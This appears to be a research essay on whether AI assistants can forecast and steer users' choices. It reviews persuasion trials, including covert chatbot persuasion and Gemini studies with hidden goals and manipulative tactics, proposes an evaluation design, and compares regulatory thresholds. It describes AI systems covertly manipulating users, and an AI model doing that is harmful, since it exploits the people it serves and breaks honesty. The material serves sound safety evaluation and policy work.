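Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. Covert persuasion moved the vote 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation moved it 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

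The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income, raising it in only 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to prompt more talk about economics. When the chatbot did raise basic income, its sentences on the subject typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

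A lack of openings for covert arguments can't explain the whole difference. The researchers estimated the effect on people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, and it was only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Timing may account for some of the rest, because the open conversation came just before the final questions, while many covert arguments were weeks old. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey but did not run it, so nobody knows how long the 21-point effect lasted.

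A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. In ordinary use, an assistant's influence may therefore depend more on how often it can raise a subject than on how well it knows the user.

### Steering without an edge

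The open conversations steered people using little personal information about them, so steering does not require even a small predictive edge. None of the researchers asked participants beforehand whether they would change their minds. But in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, 48% of the people who at first opposed the position they were to discuss supported it after talking to the AI, which gives some idea of how such predictions might have compared with the outcome.

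If all of these opponents had predicted that they would not end up supporting the position, they would have been right 52% of the time. An outsider who predicted that all of them would switch would have been right 48% of the time. The outsider's edge would therefore be minus 4 points, even though the AI would have won over nearly half of the opponents.

If the forecasts were probabilities, an outsider who gave everyone a 48% chance of switching would score better than people who were certain they would not switch. But the outsider could get that figure from earlier conversations with other people, without knowing anything about any one participant.

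These trials provide little evidence about offers, such as the gym pass, that exploit a person's mistaken predictions about their own behavior, because someone can predict their own habits perfectly and still find an argument convincing.

### What longer histories might add

None of these trials tested whether a persuader does better with access to months of a person's conversations. The profiles they used contained a few demographic facts, a short explanation of an opinion, or a job and some hobbies. An assistant that has helped someone through arguments, purchases and changes of mind may have seen which reasons work on them, so the gain of 0.43 points may not apply to it.

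Participants in the eight-week trial who already used AI could bring over a document from their usual assistant describing their preferences and background. But all three groups had this option, so the results don't show what that information added.

Researchers have tested longer memory and fuller profiles in simulations. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, language models scored significantly higher when they had a client's full profile. The system in *MERIT* (2026), which uses memories of past conversations to persuade particular personas, outperformed other memory systems at advancing its goal and staying consistent over time. But a judge model scored the conversations in *Ψ-Bench*, and *MERIT* used personas, so neither result shows that real people would change their minds. The experiments by Park and colleagues also showed that simulated people can react too strongly.

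*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is the closest trial with real people. In it, 992 participants talked with a model about their relationships once a day for five days. One version of the model had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile from a detailed survey, and a third had no personal information. The trial measured how participants responded to advice, and the models had no set outcome to steer them towards.

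On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the version without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the difference. Willingness rose in all three groups over the five days. Compared with no personalisation, it rose faster with the survey version but not with the memory version.

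Memory may also have had two other effects, though the evidence comes from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons. In a separate task at the end, people who had used the memory version accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions from an AI than people without personalisation did, but no more impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal details had also grown faster during the week. If that continued over months, a model's memory could itself lead people to tell it more.

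Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's first four weeks of chats to estimate how often the covert chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest. The chat histories predicted what people would talk about, but participants with more predicted openings were no more persuaded.

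## How to measure the edge in an AI assistant

The trials described so far don't show how large a predictive edge, if any, an AI assistant with months of a user's conversations has over that user. AI companies test their models for manipulation, but they measure how often a model tries to manipulate people or how much it changes their minds, not whether it can forecast people's choices better than those people can themselves.

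### What current tests measure

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a large test of this kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues). The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, they rated a plan to let police use live facial recognition, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of them then read flip cards with short arguments for one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal without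 those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants rated the options again and could act on their view, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment. The table shows shares calculated from the published counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or Gemini argued for.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
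|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where the share of people it persuaded to switch was 27 to 30 percentage points higher than with the cards. In health, it beat the cards only when the researchers told it to manipulate, and chance could explain the small differences in donations and in payments for supplements. Because the cards also argued for one side, the figures measure Gemini's advantage over a one-sided leaflet. Its effect compared with no persuasion could be larger.

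Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test on British volunteers may be a poor guide to how a model affects people elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. They found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. They conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict whether it succeeds.

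That conclusion is plausible, but the policy results are weak evidence for it. Only about 500 people in each version could switch sides, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 9 points, and the observed gap was under 4. Gemini may also have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The tactics were also hard to identify, and the model used to detect them agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

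The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models are willing to attempt harmful persuasion, rather than whether they succeed. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 claims, from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. A second model played a user who doubted the claim, and a third judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Counting attempts makes sense because researchers can't ethically try to recruit real people to terrorism, and an argument that fails with one person may work on another.

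A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on a low reasoning setting and about 25% on a high one. These rates are useful for checking a model's safeguards, but they don't show whether anyone would have been persuaded.

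Other tests have similar gaps. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok wins 8% of the time in a game where it tries to make another language model say a secret word, but no people take part in the game. *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures how often people pick the option that an AI is steering them towards. That rate overstates the steering effect, because some of them would have picked the option anyway.

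None of these tests compares a model's forecasts of people's choices with people's own forecasts. In Google DeepMind's studies, participants reported their current opinion but not what they expected to choose after the conversation. In FAR.AI's tests, nobody makes a choice.

Simply adding a self-forecast to Google DeepMind's design would give a misleading answer, for the same reason as in the laboratory game with two squares. In the finance studies, 65% of the people who began on the opposite side from the manipulative Gemini switched. Predicting that all of them would switch would therefore have been 30 percentage points more accurate than predicting that none would, and making that prediction only required knowing what Gemini was about to do. Researchers need to score the assistant's forecasts before anyone tries to steer people.

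### A test in six steps

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant can predict which users will attend the free online classes they have signed up for. Classes suit the purpose because the provider records attendance automatically, and people probably overestimate how often they will turn up, as they do with gyms. The test could work like this:

1. On Sunday, each person states the chance that they will attend each of the coming week's classes. The researchers pay them for accuracy.
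2. At the same time, the assistant forecasts the same attendances from a stated body of information, such as three months of the person's chats. It also makes a forecast from their age and job alone, and another from no personal information.
3. Nobody intervenes during the week. The researchers then score both sides against the attendance register, and the difference is the predictive edge.
4. A random third of the participants repeat the exercise a month later with similar classes. If their own attendance varies a lot from one round to the next, that may explain why neither side forecasts well.
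5. The assistant predicts how much each of several messages would change each person's chance of attending. The researchers send the messages at random, and send some people nothing.
6. In the last round, the researchers randomly divide people into three groups. One gets no message, one gets the message that worked best on average, and one gets whichever message the assistant picks for each person.

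Researchers could base the last step on existing studies. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run its studies, but cautions that behaviour in those studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### Paying for forecasts without changing behaviour

People need a reason to forecast honestly rather than to sound diligent. One method is to pay them €1 minus the squared error of their forecast, the error that the Brier score averages, because their expected payment is then highest when they report what they believe. Someone who believes they have a 70% chance of attending can expect 79 cents if they say 70%, but only 70 cents if they say 100%.

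This rule also pays people to make their forecasts come true. Someone who forecasts a 95% chance of attending gets almost the full €1 for attending and about 10 cents for staying away, so they earn 90 cents more by going. The researchers can weaken this incentive by collecting 20 forecasts from each person and paying for one picked at random afterwards. The reward for making any one forecast come true then averages 4.5 cents.

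Asking people a question may change what they do, even if they aren't paid to answer. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests in which researchers asked some people to predict their own behaviour or state their intentions. Asking increased the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations on average, or roughly 10 percentage points if half of the people would have done it without being asked. The effect was larger for students and for behaviours that are easy or socially desirable.

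Later evidence suggests a much smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 health trials and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or 2 to 3 percentage points for a behavior that about half of people do. The six trials whose plans were published in advance showed no effect on average (−0.02), while the other 37 averaged 0.09. This gap suggests the older estimates are too high, because trials that find an effect are more likely to be published. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), commenting on the 2015 review, had already concluded that the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

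Even a small effect from asking people could spoil a test of a small edge. Suppose that being asked leads 3 people in 100 to say they will attend, and then to go, when they would otherwise have stayed at home. If the assistant had forecast that they would stay at home, 3 wins for the assistant become 3 wins for the people, and the measured edge falls by 6 points.

The researchers can check for this by leaving a random group of people unasked and comparing their attendance with that of the people who were asked. They can also score the assistant's forecasts for the unasked group, to see whether it predicts people less well once they have stated their own forecast.

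### Giving both sides the same information

The assistant might predict a person's choices better than the person does only because it has better records. If it can count how many classes the person has missed and the person has to rely on memory, the edge reflects both having the record and making better use of it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether language models predict their own behaviour better than an outsider with the same information. A model predicted its own future behaviour from a record of its past behaviour, and another model made the same predictions from the same record. The outsider's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what happened, while the model's own had a correlation of 0.19. Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's record. The useful information was in the record, and a model gained no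 advantage from the record being about itself. People may well differ, since they know about plans that no record contains, but the same test would work for them.

In the test of online classes, the researchers could show a random half of the participants their attendance record before they forecast. Suppose the assistant's edge is 8 points over people who don't see their record and 3 points over those who do. Then 5 of the 8 points come from information that the provider could share with its users. The 8-point figure also matters, because in everyday life most people forecast without looking at their records.

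A second check is to give the assistant somebody else's chat history. If it forecasts the person's choices just as well, it is relying on what people generally do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly includes a case with no true difference when it compares versions of a model, to check that the method doesn't find one.

### From forecasts to steering

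As with the gym's texts, researchers can check response predictions only for groups. Suppose the assistant picks the half of participants it predicts will respond most to a reminder. If reminders raise attendance by 6 points in that half and by 2 points in the other, the assistant can predict responses to some extent. If reminders raise attendance by 4 points in both halves, the assistant can't predict responses, even if it forecasts ordinary attendance well.

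People could make the same prediction about themselves by stating their chance of attending with and without a reminder. Payday borrowers overestimated how much a cash offer would change their borrowing, so an assistant might have an edge in predicting how much an offer or reminder changes a person's behaviour, even where it has none in predicting the behaviour itself.

The last step is to calculate the personalisation gain, which is attendance in the group that received individually chosen messages minus attendance in the group that received the best general message.

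The test could also show whether a larger edge leads to more steering, which none of the studies so far has tried to establish. People who have seen their own record should forecast themselves better, so the assistant's edge over them should be smaller. If individually chosen messages also move them less than they move people who haven't seen their record, the edge probably matters. If the messages work equally well on both groups, the assistant is steering people in some way that doesn't depend on their misjudging themselves. Seeing the record might change attendance too, so within each half, the researchers would need to compare people who get messages with people who don't.

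Attending a class is harmless, so the test is ethical but limited in what it can show. Akbulut and colleagues had the same problem. They used invented funds and supplements because researchers can't justify causing participants real harm.

### How easy choices hide an edge

The choice of classes can determine the result. Someone who has never missed their Monday class will correctly predict that they will attend the next one, and so will the assistant, so cases like this can't reveal an edge.

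Suppose a test includes 1,000 attendances, of which 900 are this easy. Among the other 100, only the assistant is right in 35 and only the person is right in 15. The edge is 20 percentage points for the hard cases but 2 points for the whole test. A developer could report either figure, and a company that wants its assistant to look harmless could shrink the edge further by adding more easy cases.

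Accuracy also limits how often people and the assistant can differ. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits for two medical tests on the same patients, which also apply to forecasts. If people are right 95% of the time and the assistant 97%, exactly one of them is right in at least 2% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, this rises to about 8%. The remaining cases, more than nine in ten, don't help show which is more accurate.

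Researchers can avoid this problem by picking classes that earlier participants found hard to predict, but they must choose before they see the results. If they kept only the cases that the participants had got wrong, the participants would score zero and the assistant could not do worse.

### How many cases the test needs

Both sides forecast the same attendances, so each case scores +1 if only the assistant is right, −1 if only the person is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the edge, δ. If d is the share of cases in which exactly one side is right, the variance of a single score is d − δ², which is close to d when the edge is small. The standard error of the average over n independent cases is therefore about √(d/n).

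By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge and a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, when there is none. For that, the edge has to be about 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, so the number of cases needed is:

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

With d = 0.30 and an edge of 2 points, n is 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.02², or about 5,900. The calculation is similar for a steering effect, which is measured by comparing two separate groups of people. In that case, n is the number of people in each group, and the sum of the two groups' variances replaces d. That sum is about 0.5 if about half of each group makes the choice.

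| Difference to detect | Cases needed to detect an edge (d = 0.30) | People needed in each group to detect a steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 240 | 390 |
| 5 points | 940 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 5,900 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 23,500 | 39,000 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. In the German study of jobseekers, the algorithm's edge was 1.7 percentage points, and exactly one of the two predictions was right in 31% of cases. Detecting that edge reliably would take about 8,400 jobseekers, but the study had 1,158.

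Easy cases make the test larger without adding information. For the 100 hard attendances in the example above, d is 0.50 and the edge is 20 points, so the formula gives a sample of about 100 cases. For the full mixture, d is 0.05 and the edge is 2 points, so the test needs about 980 cases, of which roughly 100 are hard.

Scoring people and the assistant on the same cases reduces the number of forecasts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two language models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels out when their scores are compared. If people were right 65% of the time and the assistant 67%, but on different cases, the test would need about 8,800 forecasts from each side instead of 5,900 shared cases. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares versions of the standard test for paired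 results, which uses only the cases where exactly one side is right. The most cautious version, the exact conditional test, is noticeably worse at detecting real differences.

Testing whether an assistant can predict who will respond to a message takes more people than testing whether the message steers people at all. To detect a 5-point difference in the message's effect between the half of people predicted to respond most and the other half, researchers need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, because each half has to include people with and without the message. That makes about 12,600 in total, four times as many as they would need to detect a 5-point effect of the message itself.

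A small test can miss a real effect. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller version of the manipulation study, with 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flip-card condition. When rates are near 50%, a comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative tactics than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Kowal and colleagues object in their follow-up that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average, and that the test included too few people to show whether the increase was real. They consider it more likely than not that the newer model was more persuasive.

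A developer that finds no steering effect should report how large an effect the test could have missed. If a test with 1,000 people in each group measures an effect of zero, the true effect could still plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to +4 percentage points.

### Repeated choices by the same person

The formula assumes that the 5,900 cases are independent. Asking 295 people about 20 classes each usually won't satisfy that assumption, because one person's choices tend to be related. Someone who overestimates their attendance this week will probably do so next week too. Once the assistant has learned to discount that person's optimism, it may win on most of their 20 classes because of that one habit.

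The correction depends on ρ (rho), which measures how similar the results are within one person. It is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if they are all the same. With m cases per person, the total number of cases has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large.

If ρ is 0.2 and each person forecasts 20 classes, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the test needs about 28,000 forecasts from 1,400 people. Each person's 20 classes count as about four independent cases, and at this ρ, adding more classes could never raise that above five. So the test needs at least 1,200 people to detect a 2-point edge, however many forecasts each one makes.

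Evaluators of language models often overlook this. Questions about the same passage are related in the same way as choices by the same person. Miller found that accounting for this relationship tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Estimating the standard error at half its true size makes a test appear to have four times as many cases as it has.

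Libraries for comparing evaluation results, such as *evalci* (2026), can make the correction if researchers specify which cases belong together. In the test of online classes, they would have to group cases by person. They might also need to group them by class, because a power cut would keep hundreds of people away from the same class and make all the forecasts about them right or wrong together.

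## Where an evaluation threshold could be set

A developer that has measured an assistant's edge or its steering effect still has to decide which result is bad enough to delay a release. Companies and lawmakers have written several thresholds for manipulation, but none specifies how large a steering effect is too large.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on *critical capability levels*, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation that September. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe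 scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change a great deal. The definition gives no figure for "substantially" and doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. It also covers only misuse, or harm by "threat actors" who get hold of a model's abilities, so it may not cover a company that uses its own assistant to sell customers a bad loan.

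Google DeepMind can still sell a model that reaches the level, but it would first have to write a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company would consider how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and whether other public models are just as capable and less protected.

King describes Google DeepMind's manipulation studies as the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro against this risk. In the finance studies, Gemini persuaded 27 to 30 percentage points more people to switch sides than the flip cards did. It is hard to reach a verdict from such results because the definition doesn't establish whether a difference of that size is substantial.

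Google's earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no significant increase in effectiveness. That comparison can reveal a sudden jump, but it could miss a gradual increase in which each model is slightly more persuasive than the last and no single step is large enough to detect.

### OpenAI's changes of approach

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, on a scale from low to critical. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the critical level, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their own interests. This amounted to a limit on the steering effect of close to 100%.

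OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a risk category. Under the new rules, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but didn't specify which ones it fails. Instead, the company bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and investigates misuse.

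thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, the fourth risk it covers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

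OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. The changes Axios describes concern security, monitoring and training, not persuasion. OpenAI was still using the framework to judge a new model's hacking ability in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1.

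### European rules

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also covers distortion that is only an effect of the system, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended it. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include overestimating one's own self-control.

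The Act's rules on elections depend more on intent. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) notes that an AI system linked to elections counts as high-risk only if its maker intends it to influence elections. Intent is hard to prove for a system with many uses, so tools for political microtargeting could escape the rule.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess. The definition covers the use of "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories choose their own criteria for what is acceptable, so the code doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

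Regulators and companies are still working out how to apply this. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories discussed how to write realistic scenarios, such as ones involving chatbots or widely distributed AI-generated content, that could guide the tests.

None of these rules on manipulation mentions predicting individuals' behaviour. The closest phrase is "personalised targeting", but a campaign can target people by age or religion without forecasting their choices better than they do themselves. Article 5 bans predicting solely from someone's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime, but that ban does not concern steering people's choices.

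### Three possible limits

A regulator that wanted a number could attach it to the predictive edge, to the steering effect, or to the total harm. The figures below are only illustrations:

- An edge limit: the assistant may not forecast its users' choices more than 5 percentage points better than they do.
- A steering limit: the assistant may not shift the share of people who make a choice by more than 5 points compared with a control group.
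- A harm limit: the steering effect, multiplied by the number of people reached and by the average harm per changed choice, may not exceed €1 million a year.

Four cases show how these limits differ. In the first, a lender signs up 20,000 borrowers who overestimate their self-control by 0.01, as in the credit model, and all of them pay a penalty they didn't expect. In the second, an assistant forecasts people's class attendance 30 points better than they do, but stores the forecasts in a file that nobody uses. In the third, a chatbot with no personal data explains a product's merits to 100,000 people and raises the share who buy it by 20 points. In the fourth, an assistant lists its owner's product first for all 10 million of its users, which raises the share who buy it by 1 point.

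| Case | Edge limit (5 points) | Steering limit (5 points) | Harm limit (€1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan contract | Depends on which choices the test includes | Exceeded (100 points) | Exceeded if a changed choice costs over €50 |
| Predictor with no means of influence | Exceeded (30 points) | Met (0 points) | Met (€0) |
| Persuasive chatbot | Met (no edge) | Exceeded (20 points) | Exceeded if a changed choice costs over €50 |
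| Product listed first | Met (no edge) | Met (1 point) | Exceeded if a changed choice costs over €10 |

The edge limit works badly because, as in the credit model, the lender's 100-point edge exists only on its own menu of repayment plans. An evaluator who didn't know about that menu would find almost no edge. Lowering the limit from 5 points to 1 wouldn't fix this, and it would catch more harmless predictors.

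The unused forecasts are harmless while they stay unused, but they might become valuable if the company later lets the assistant send messages or set prices. Evaluators can account for this by testing how well the model steers people when it has the means of influence the finished product is likely to have. Google DeepMind already tries to equip models in its tests as others would equip them in practice, and signatories of the European code promise to match their tests to the expected use.

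The persuasive chatbot example shows a weakness of the steering limit: it treats all influence alike. A 20-point effect would be welcome if the chatbot were persuading people to book a cancer screening. Few people would want a rule that stopped Claude from raising donations to Save the Children by explaining what the donations achieve. The harm limit counts an honest conversation that leaves people better off as zero harm or less.

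### One point across 10 million users

The assistant that lists its owner's product first changes 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 choices. That is five times as many as the chatbot changed, although the chatbot's effect was 20 times as large. If each changed purchase costs the buyer €10, the total cost is €1 million. If each costs €100, the total is €10 million.

The steering limit doesn't cover this case, and Google DeepMind's level probably wouldn't either, because a 1-point shift is hard to call substantial. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is even harder to meet. To cause even $100 billion in damage, the 100,000 changed choices would have to cost an average of $1 million each. The newer governance framework counts losses of over $1 billion from a single incident, which would still require an average of more than $10,000 per choice. Under those definitions, ordinary consumer harm from steering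 will almost never qualify, however many people it affects.

The harm from changed votes can't be calculated by multiplying their number by a fixed harm per vote. If 100,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 200,000 votes, which is enough to reverse a win by 150,000 votes but not a win by a million. The harm per changed vote therefore ranges from nearly zero to enormous depending on the margin, which nobody knows beforehand. A regulator could reasonably set a separate limit on the number of changed votes, without assigning them a monetary value.

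An average can also hide large losses to a few people. An average loss of €10 per changed choice could mean that 100,000 people each overpaid by €10 for coffee, or that 99,000 lost nothing and 1,000 lost €1,000 each. Most people would consider the second outcome worse, especially if those 1,000 were already in debt. A harm limit could give extra weight to large individual losses, or cap the loss to any one person.

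Companies might try to stay under the limit by splitting up their products. Ten assistants with a million users each would change 10,000 choices apiece. If all ten run on the same model, the limit could apply to their combined total, following the European code, which includes people who use a model inside other companies' products in its count of that model's users. Ten rival companies with ten different models would be harder to regulate this way, because each could meet the limit while together they changed 100,000 choices.

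### Uncertain numbers

The harm limit depends on three figures, and before release a developer may not know any of them well. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight.

A small trial can miss a steering effect that would matter in a large product. If a test with 1,000 people in each group finds no effect, the true effect could still be about 4 percentage points, which across 10 million users would be 400,000 changed choices. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. If a regulator applied the same caution to manipulation, a small laboratory trial would not be enough to clear a popular assistant.

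The company could run a much larger trial on its own users. If it showed a random 1% of its 10 million users a neutral order of products, comparing those 100,000 people with everyone else would reliably detect an effect of about half a percentage point. The company would have to plan the trial before launching the feature, and an outside auditor would need access to the results.

A steering limit can apply to a model before release, while a harm limit would apply once the product is in use. The two could work together if the laboratory result determined how cautiously a company had to release the model. For example, the company might have to start with 100,000 of its 10 million users and measure the effect on them before adding the rest.

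### Objections

A helpful assistant also has to predict its user. If it knows that someone underestimates how long a tax return takes, it can remind them a week earlier, or it can sell them an expensive last-minute filing service. The predictive edge is the same in both cases, so it doesn't prove manipulation, and limiting it would reward companies for building assistants that understand people less well.

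This objection rules out using the edge as a limit, but a large edge could still serve as a warning, much as Google DeepMind uses *alert thresholds* to flag models that may soon reach a capability level. Evaluators would learn from it which choices a user tends to misjudge, and could then check whether the assistant corrects those mistakes or makes money from them. Researchers can also test forecasts without steering anyone into harm.

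**Small effects may fade.** In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after about ten months. If a 1-point effect faded at the same rate, about 15,000 of the 100,000 changed opinions would remain.

How much a temporary change of opinion matters depends on whether people act before it fades. It can decide a vote held the day after the conversation, but not one held after it has faded. Someone who signs a loan contract is still bound by it after changing their mind. A harm limit should therefore count the choices people make rather than the opinions they express in a survey.

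**Small effects may cancel out.** Two parties with equally persuasive chatbots might each win over the same number of voters. But when a company's assistant recommends the company's own product, usually no one in the conversation is arguing for a competing one.

The same message can also move people in opposite directions. At the gym, a text brought in 12 members and put off 3, so it changed 15 choices for a net effect of 9. Similarly, a net effect of 100,000 purchases might mean that 300,000 people bought the product because of its position and 200,000 avoided it for the same reason. If both groups ended up with something worse for them, 500,000 people were harmed. An ordinary trial measures only the net effect, so it can understate the harm.

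**Laboratory effects may not carry over to ordinary use.** The evidence for this is strong. In the eight-week trial, covert arguments during ordinary use moved people far less than one openly persuasive conversation did. Laboratory tests may also understate the effect, because they are short and participants may be on their guard. Google DeepMind's studies cover typed conversation, and King lists audio, video and AI agents as subjects for future research.

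Measuring effects after release would address this, and regulators have begun to discuss it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting in July 2026 the EU's AI Office considered how information about real-world use could complement tests before release. This fits OpenAI's preference for monitoring, but the monitoring OpenAI describes is meant to detect misuse, such as influence operations. It could expose a network of fake accounts without revealing whether the assistant itself was nudging ordinary users, because measuring that effect requires a comparison group.

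**Someone has to decide what counts as harm.** An overpriced loan is an easy case because the customer loses money. Whether supporting a universal basic income harms voters is a political question, and a regulator that answered it would be taking sides. In politics, a rule about methods of persuasion is easier to defend. It could forbid invented evidence and hidden aims on any side while allowing honest argument.

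### Restricting the means of influence

Some rules limit what a company may do to its users, regardless of how capable its model is. Such rules already exist outside AI. American limits on credit card fees, for example, saved customers money without reducing what banks knew about them.

For AI assistants, the obvious candidates are hidden sponsorship and covert goals. A rule could require companies to disclose when someone has paid for a recommendation, or ban such payments. It could also require them to tell users about any aim the assistant has apart from helping them, such as keeping them subscribed. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is a rule of this type because it restricts a use of the model without limiting its persuasive ability.

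Such rules work well for the loan contract, because a regulator can read the penalty clause without measuring anyone's self-control. They rightly don't restrict the unused forecasts. They would stop the persuasive chatbot only if it hid its purpose or lied, so an honest sales conversation with a disclosed purpose would remain legal even if it had a 20-point effect. For the product listed first, a label such as "our own brand" might help a little, but many people would still choose the top item because it is convenient.

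A covert goal is harder to find than a penalty clause. An auditor who can read the assistant's written instructions could look for a covert goal there. The auditor could also ask the assistant the same questions with and without a sponsor's payment and compare its recommendations. Either method could miss a goal that comes from training. An assistant trained to maximise renewals might learn to talk people out of cancelling, although nobody told it to. To detect that, someone would have to measure how many people cancel after talking to it, which is a test of the steering effect.

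Restrictions burden people who don't need protecting. A cap on interest can hurt well-informed borrowers, as in the credit model, and a ban on automatic renewal would annoy subscribers who want the newspaper every month. Narrow rules avoid most of this. For example, a service could keep automatic renewal as long as cancelling took no more effort than signing up. But companies can usually find a way to influence people that a narrow rule doesn't cover, so regulators would have to keep adding rules.

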